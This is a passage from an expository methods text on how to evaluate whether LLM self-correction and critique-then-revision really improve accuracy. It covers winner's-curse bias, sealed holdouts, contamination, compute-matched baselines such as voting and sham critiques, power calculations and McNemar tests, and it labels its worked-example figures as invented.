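In the 2026 study, revision helped more on BBEH's free-answer questions than on its multiple-choice ones. But the two groups contain different questions, so the response type may not explain the gap. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues asked the same questions in both forms in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025). They gave six models up to five rounds of revision on DisambiguationQA, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and TinyTruthfulQA, a small set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table averages their results for the plainest prompt.

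| Questions | Form | First answer | After two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA | Free answer | 21.3% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| DisambiguationQA | Multiple choice | 36.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| TinyTruthfulQA | Free answer | 73.3% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| TinyTruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 57.5% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

Models changed their free answers more often than their multiple-choice answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. With multiple choice, they tended to keep the option they had picked, whether or not it was correct. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that free answers improve quickly at first and then drift away from the question, while multiple-choice answers improve slowly. The averages support this only for DisambiguationQA. On TinyTruthfulQA, free answers got slightly worse in the first round and never returned to their starting level.

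Models do not always stick to their chosen options. Haiku changed at least a quarter of its multiple-choice answers on BBEH. The review prompt and the model probably matter as much as the question format. Grading also differed between the two formats, since a language model judged the free answers while a program matched the chosen options.

A model is also more likely to repair a wrong answer by luck when it is given options to choose from, as the random-guessing calculation for CommonSenseQA showed. Repair rates from the two forms are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same questions.

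### Choosing the best prompt or round

Researchers can create a gain by looking at the test results before deciding which procedure to report. In Rahmani and colleagues' round-by-round scores, Qwen2.5-3B began with 20.0% on the free-answer DisambiguationQA questions, reached 27.5% after the second round and fell to 21.7% by the fifth. Reporting the best round would show a gain of 7.5 points, while committing to five rounds in advance would show 1.7. Choosing the best round separately for each of the six models would raise the average gain from 0.4 points to 3.8.

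Choosing prompts and thresholds carries the same risk. Suppose ten useless review prompts each repair about 5% of all answers and break about 5%. On 200 test questions, the net gain of any one prompt will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the ten vary independently, the best of them will show a gain of 3.4 points on average. With 2,000 questions, this false gain shrinks to 1.1 points.

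This is often called the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it occurs even though nobody trains the model on the test questions, because the prompt with the highest score tends to have been lucky on them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect with a program that searches for better instructions. When the program used 16 questions from a text-classification benchmark to choose among them, the estimated gain was 5.5 points too high. With a larger set, the estimate was only 0.7 points too high, and the true gain from the chosen instructions was 11.4 points instead of 5.8.

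The remedy is to make every choice, including the number of rounds and the stopping rule, on a separate development set, then test the chosen procedure once on held-out questions. If researchers adjust the prompt after seeing the held-out result, those questions become part of the development set.

### A sealed holdout

Chen and colleagues, whose study separated content changes from format changes, split each benchmark in half at random and encrypted the answer labels for the held-out half. On the development half, they tuned a rule that accepts a revision only if the model's confidence in its first draft is below a threshold. They fixed the threshold before decrypting the held-out labels.

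Of the 25 settings tested this way, only Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA looked promising. There, a rule with perfect hindsight, which accepted every helpful revision and rejected every harmful one, would beat the better of two simple policies, always revising and never revising, by 2.6 points. On the sealed half, the actual rule beat the better policy by 0.5 points, or one question out of 200, and had no significant advantage over accepting the same number of revisions at random.

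The 2.6 and 0.5 points measure different things, so the fall from one to the other doesn't measure the winner's curse. The 2.6 points are an upper limit that no real rule is likely to reach, and they cover only questions where the grader could read both answers. The researchers also judged this setting promising using the best of five confidence signals, which they had picked on the development data. The 0.5 points are a change in ordinary accuracy, with a signal fixed beforehand.

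In the paper's like-for-like comparison on the sealed questions, the rule missed 83% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought, or five questions out of six. So the model's confidence was a poor guide to which revisions to accept, even though some benefit was available.

### Unseen tasks and new material

Testing on new questions from the same benchmark guards against choosing a prompt that did well by chance, but the benchmark itself may still happen to favor revision. Stav and colleagues chose their tasks because revision seemed likely to help. That is a reasonable way to find out whether it ever helps, but the results can't show how often it helps on tasks in general. Their correlations are similarly limited because they cover the same 23 BBEH tasks on which the researchers measured the gains.

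To test unseen tasks, researchers would first rate new tasks for verifiability and predict which will gain from revision. They would then run the same revision procedure on every task and publish all the results, including failures. Chen and colleagues' sealed test doesn't cover unseen tasks either, since they tuned a separate threshold for each model and benchmark and didn't test whether a threshold would carry over to another task.

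Even an unseen task may contain questions from the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for this contamination by giving models only the start of a question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of the text, and gave the right final answer to 63.8% when given the first 80%. Bilal and colleagues reported a gain of 2.6 points from refinement on the same benchmark, using a model of the same name.

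Contamination affects both the draft and the revision, so it doesn't automatically create a gain, but it can make one look smaller or larger. Memorised answers leave fewer errors to repair, while a model that recalls the right answer only on its second attempt will appear to have corrected itself.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) warns that tests based on partial questions produce both false positives and false negatives. A model may guess a short, predictable ending that it has never seen, or fail to recite a question that it has seen.

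Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by generating new problems. Stechly and colleagues chose their puzzles partly for this reason, and a program can produce fresh SAT formulas in any number and at any difficulty. The model's training data will include similar problems, but almost certainly not these. Subjects such as law or history need questions published after the model's training ended, and researchers have to check the dates for each model. Exam questions from early 2026 may be new to one model in a comparison but part of another's training data.

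## A worked design for a fair comparison

Suppose a team claims that one round of critique and revision makes a model more accurate on competition mathematics. The study below tests that claim by comparing five procedures, or arms. The team finalizes every prompt and setting using development questions, then runs all five arms on the same held-out problems. Numbers without a cited source are invented.

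### Five arms from one set of drafts

For each question, the model writes three independent solutions. The first is both the single-pass answer and the draft for every kind of revision, and all three take part in the vote. The model then revises the draft once under each of three conditions.

| Arm | What happens after the draft | Tokens written | What refinement's lead over this arm would show |
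|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Nothing | 500 | The procedure improves on the draft |
| Repeated sampling | More solutions and a vote, at refinement's measured cost | 1,300 | Refinement is a better use of the same tokens |
| Second look | Revision without a critique | 1,000 | Adding a critique helps |
| Sham critique | Revision after a critique of another problem | 1,300 | The content of the critique matters |
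| Refinement | Critique, then revision | 1,300 | – |

The second look and the sham critique, two of the controls from the code-repair experiments, have to run on the same questions as refinement. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* used revision without a critique on its logic problems and word games and with one on its other two benchmarks, so its results can't show what the critique added.

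For the sham critique, the team can adapt the placebo from *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a critique changes the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens. The placebo was a critique of the model's solution to another problem. The team shuffles the real critiques among the questions so that each draft gets a critique of similar length written for a different draft. The model doesn't have to write the sham, but the team still counts 300 tokens for it to keep the two arms comparable.

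Shuffling also mismatches verdicts and drafts, so a correct draft may receive a critique that lists three errors. If refinement beats this sham, the gain could come from the critique's explanation of the error or only from its verdict that there is one. The team can separate these by adding a second sham that swaps critiques only between drafts that received the same verdict.

Each pair of arms should differ in only one respect. Maniparambil and colleagues ran a small accuracy test in which a model resumed its own failed solutions. On 19 problems it had never solved in eight attempts, the model was right 9.3% of the time with a critique and 4.3% without. But the critique condition restarted each solution at the sentence flagged in the critique, while the control restarted at a fixed depth, so a better restarting point could explain some of the gain. The critic had also seen the reference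 solution, so, as the researchers say, this was not self-correction.

### What every arm has in common

Every arm gets the same task description, format instruction for the final answer, extraction program and token cap per call. The revision prompts repeat the format instruction word for word. The critique prompt instructs the model to report any error it finds, or to state that it found none.

The same token cap can still affect the arms differently. Under Mirzaei's 1,024-token cap, methods that wrote one solution lost 10% or more of their MATH-500 answers, while methods that drew several samples lost well under 1%, because a vote needs only some of its solutions to finish. If drafts average 500 tokens, a cap of 4,000 might be enough, and the team can use the development questions to check that almost every draft finishes.

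The extraction program needs its own test before the study starts. Mirzaei tested the program on the correct answers to all 1,819 questions in the two full benchmarks. It accepted every answer in each of six superficially different forms, such as with extra spaces or a full stop at the end.

All the arms also run at the same temperature. Setting it to zero would remove most of the randomness, but Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions (the square of the standard deviation) triples. Changing the temperature can also change the average score.

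### Matching the budget

Refinement uses 1,300 tokens: 500 for the draft, 300 for the critique and 500 for the revision. One solution uses 500 tokens, so the same budget allows 2.6 samples. The team calculates this number from the average token counts it measures in the final run, because revisions are often longer or shorter than planned.

A vote needs a whole number of samples, so the team interpolates on the curve of accuracy against tokens used. Suppose a vote scores 50% with two samples (1,000 tokens) and 55% with three (1,500 tokens). A budget of 1,300 tokens, enough for 2.6 samples, is 60% of the way between them, so the interpolated score is 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 53%. Taking three samples on a random 60% of the questions and two on the rest would give the same expected score.

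The two-sample vote needs a tie rule, because two different answers always tie. If the first answer wins ties, the second sample never changes the result, so two samples score the same as one. Choosing at random between tied answers gives the same score on average. Counting a tie as wrong is much harsher, since both samples then have to be right.

Since a second sample is useless without a third, the team can make better use of 1,300 tokens by taking three samples on 80% of the questions and one on the other 20%. This uses an average of 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.2 × 500 = 1,300 tokens per question. The expected score is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54%, one point higher than interpolating between the scores for two and three samples. The study uses this mix as its baseline because it makes the comparison fairer.

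The tokens a model reads also cost money. If each question is 150 tokens long, the model reads 150 tokens for the draft, 650 for the critique and 950 for the revision, or 1,750 in total. If a token read costs a quarter as much as a token written, this adds the equivalent of about 440 written tokens to refinement, but only about 40 to each sample. Refinement then costs 3.2 times as much as one sample. *TIPCODER* (2026), a study of code generation, itemises costs similarly, counting everything its scoring model reads and measuring waiting time separately.

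### How many questions

Suppose that revision repairs 10% of all answers and breaks 5%, for a net gain of 5 points. The uncertainty depends on the variance of the differences between the two arms, question by question. If r is the share repaired and b the share broken, then

variance = r + b − (r − b)² = 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475

With 150 questions, the 95% interval is the measured gain plus or minus 6.1 points (1.96 × √(0.1475 ÷ 150)). It would run from about −1 to +11 points, which includes zero. This much noise is realistic, since Mirzaei's comparisons, also on 150 questions, had intervals of between ±2.6 and ±6.3 points.

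Power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ gain²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here, n = 7.84 × 0.1475 ÷ 0.05², or about 460 questions.

If the true gain is 5 points, a study with only 150 questions would have about 36% power. Any significant gain it found would be an exaggeration, because with so few questions a gain has to exceed 6.1 points to be significant. Significant results would average about 8 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns that a literature can become distorted in this way when researchers publish mainly their significant findings.

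The number of questions also depends on how often the two arms disagree. If revision repaired 20% of answers and broke 15%, the gain would still be 5 points, but the study would need about 1,090 questions. Comparing refinement with repeated sampling will probably take more questions than comparing it with its own draft, because the vote includes fresh solutions and so is likely to disagree with refinement more often.

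A team shouldn't rely too heavily on the effect it saw in a pilot. İşcan calculated the power of the two main comparisons in the June 2026 placebo study before running it. Power was 72% and 83% if the effects were as large as in an earlier experiment, but only 16% to 38% if they were half as large. İşcan therefore decided beforehand to describe a non-significant result in the expected direction as a failure to confirm the effect, not as a refutation.

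### Testing the difference

With 460 questions and the rates above, the comparison between the single pass and refinement would look like this.

| | Refinement right | Refinement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass right | 207 | 23 |
| Single pass wrong | 46 | 184 |

The single pass gets 230 questions right (50%) and refinement gets 253 (55%). McNemar's test uses only the 69 questions on which exactly one arm is right. Its null hypothesis is that each arm is equally likely to be the one that is right. The usual statistic is

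(46 − 23)² ÷ (46 + 23) = 7.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The exact version of the test, which is the coin-toss calculation from the opening section, gives a probability of about 0.8%. The exact version is safer when few questions differ, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for these calculations, uses it whenever fewer than 25 do.

McNemar's test requires each arm to be scored right or wrong on each question. The repeated-sampling arm's score is instead a weighted average, with 20% of the weight on the first answer's result and 80% on the vote's, so it scores 0.8 when only the vote is right. For this comparison, the team subtracts one arm's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of the differences, as Miller recommends, or resamples whole questions many times, as Mirzaei did.

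### New seeds and several comparisons

A seed is the number that starts a model's random choices, so a new seed gives new drafts, critiques and revisions. One run can't show how much the result depends on the seed. The team should therefore repeat the whole procedure with different seeds, starting with the drafts, and average each arm's score on each question across runs.

Averaging over K runs shrinks only part of the variance:

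variance = variance between questions + run-to-run variance ÷ K

Suppose 0.10 of the 0.1475 is run-to-run variance. Four runs per question would lower the total to 0.0475 + 0.025 = 0.0725, and the team would need about 230 questions. This would take about twice as many tokens as one run on 460 questions, but that may be worthwhile when new competition problems are scarce. Even with unlimited runs, the team would need about 150 questions.

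Treating four runs on 230 questions as 920 independent questions makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage or are translations of one original. Miller found that accounting for such groups can make the standard error three times as large. Errors of this kind seem to be common. *Messing*, a 2026 study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

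The study compares refinement with four other arms, so the team needs to correct for multiple comparisons if it wants to report each win separately. Holm's correction sets the threshold at 1.25% for the strongest result, then 1.67%, 2.5% and 5% for the others in order of strength. To keep 80% power at the strictest threshold, the team needs about 660 questions instead of 460. If the team claims only that refinement beats all four arms, each test can use the ordinary 5% threshold, because a false claim would require a false positive in every comparison where refinement has no real advantage.

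### Three possible results

Suppose the team uses 1,000 questions, which gives an interval of about ±3 points for most differences between arms. The table shows accuracy in percent for three invented results. The last column shows the third result's scores after the team has forced a readable answer from every output.

| Arm | Result A | Result B | Result C | Result C, forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
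| Single pass | 50 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| Repeated sampling | 54 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Second look | 51 | 58 | 53 | 58 |
| Sham critique | 51 | 58 | 53 | 58 |
| Refinement | 55 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

**Refinement beats the single pass but not sampling (A).** The model seems to correct itself here, since a real critique helped much more than a second look or an irrelevant critique. But a vote among sampled answers did about as well with the same number of tokens, so there is no reason to prefer refinement. A paper that reported only the rise from 50% to 55% would be accurate but would mislead anyone deciding how to use their tokens.

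The team has also not shown that refinement and sampling are equally good. A 1-point lead with an interval of ±3 is compatible with refinement being anywhere from 2 points worse to 4 points better. To claim equality, the team would have to choose a margin in advance, say 2 points, and show that the difference lies inside it. If the two arms disagreed on a fifth of the questions, showing this would take about 4,300 questions even if the true difference were zero.

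**Refinement beats sampling but not the sham critique (B).** The procedure is worth using, but there is no good evidence that the model's criticism causes the gain. In such cases, İşcan requires a method to beat first a baseline without feedback and then a placebo of the same form. If it beats only the baseline, İşcan attributes the gain to the form of the prompt. In this example the second look did as well as the sham, so even an irrelevant comment added nothing. The practical choice would be to drop the critique and save 300 tokens per question, after checking that the second look also beats sampling when both use this smaller number of tokens.

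If the second look had scored only 54%, we would conclude instead that some kind of comment was necessary, though not necessarily one about the right problem. The comment might prompt the model to start again or write a longer solution.

**Refinement beats every other arm until the team removes format changes (C).** Refinement leads by at least 5 points as graded, but with forced answers its lead over the single pass falls from 9 points to 2, and sampling moves slightly ahead of it. Many drafts evidently contained an answer that the grader couldn't read. The sham arm had the same drafts and format instruction but didn't benefit equally, possibly because the real critique often pointed out that the final answer was missing. That feedback is useful, but a better first prompt or a higher cap would fix the same problem with less compute. Using problems with whole-number answers makes it easier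 to force an answer without changing anything else.

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) tested ways of improving Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent that alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a single attempt scored 75.7%, a vote among three attempts scored 79.2%, and one revision of a finished attempt scored 85.9% with less than half the vote's tokens. These are averages over three runs on 1,015 questions, so luck is unlikely to explain the differences. But 75.7% is low for this model on such problems, so part of the gain may come from a change in format.

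### Tasks without a vote, and tools

When answers are short but can be worded differently, a model can group them by meaning and choose the largest group. Simhadri did this for HotpotQA and counted the tokens used for grouping toward the voting method's total.

Essays and summaries rarely match word for word, so the sampling arm can't group them by answer and needs another way to choose. With this study's budget, the model could write two versions using 1,000 tokens, then use the remaining 300 to compare them and pick one. The team could instead keep the version that most resembles the others, but this requires at least three versions. The team should also report results for a version picked at random, in case the selection step chooses worse than chance. A separate, blind judge should score the final texts.

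Tools complicate the token budget because their output becomes part of the model's input, often in several calls. Simhadri counts the tokens in prompts, intermediate steps, tool results and answers across all calls. On HotpotQA, a single attempt used 9,162 tokens per question and was right 38.3% of the time, while a vote among three attempts used 27,846 and was right 44.4% of the time. That is about 24,000 tokens per correct answer for the single attempt and 63,000 for the vote.

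Token counts leave out the price of a paid search or the time it takes to run a program. *HERO* (2026), a method for refining programs, limits the number of actions instead. Each question allows three, and inspecting data, running a program or retrieving an example each uses up one. A limit like this is easy to enforce, but it treats a quick lookup and an hour-long simulation as equal. The total cost in money covers both:

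cost = cost of all tokens read and written + number of tool calls × price per call

If the tools have different prices, the team keeps a separate total for each one. The sampling arm must have the same tools, including any that can check an answer.

### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in the paper or its data:

- The exact model version, all prompts, the temperature, the token caps and the tie rule, with the number of prompts the team tried for each arm.
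- Accuracy for each arm, with the average number of tokens written, tokens read and calls per question.
- The four counts in the McNemar table for every comparison with a right-or-wrong result, from which a reader can calculate the repair and damage rates.
- The share of unreadable answers before and after revision, and the gain split into content and format changes.
- How often the critique reported an error and how often the revision changed the answer.
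- Each difference with its 95% interval, the number of questions and runs, and the number of comparisons in the correction.
- The raw outputs and the result for every question.

The last item lets others repeat the analysis. Chandrahas re-examined a published table of nine models' MMLU scores but couldn't run a paired test, because the results for individual questions weren't public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, even with 14,042 questions, and a paired test might have settled some of them.

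### A cheaper version

In the full design, the model writes 3,300 tokens per question across three solutions, one critique and three revisions, or 3.3 million tokens per run of 1,000 questions. A team that can't run all of this can start with the single pass, repeated sampling and refinement, which together take 2,300 tokens per question. If refinement doesn't beat sampling, a team that only wants to know how to use a token budget can stop there. If it does, the team can then add the second look and the sham critique, using the stored drafts and critiques, as long as it planned this from the start.

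Cutting questions is a worse way to save money than cutting arms. With 150 questions, even a complete set of arms would leave most comparisons undecided. Running three arms on 500 questions is better than running five on 300, although the second option costs slightly less.

The statistics need not add much work, because Chandrahas's library takes a table with one row per question and model, runs the paired tests, applies Holm's correction and resamples whole questions when there are repeated runs. However, its basic sample-size formula assumes that the two arms answer unrelated questions. For a rise from 50% to 55%, it gives about 1,560 questions, more than three times as many as the paired design needs. The library's simulation option can account for the overlap between the arms.

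Someone with no budget for new runs can still count the repaired, broken and unreadable answers in stored drafts and revisions. Counting these separately distinguishes content changes from format changes.
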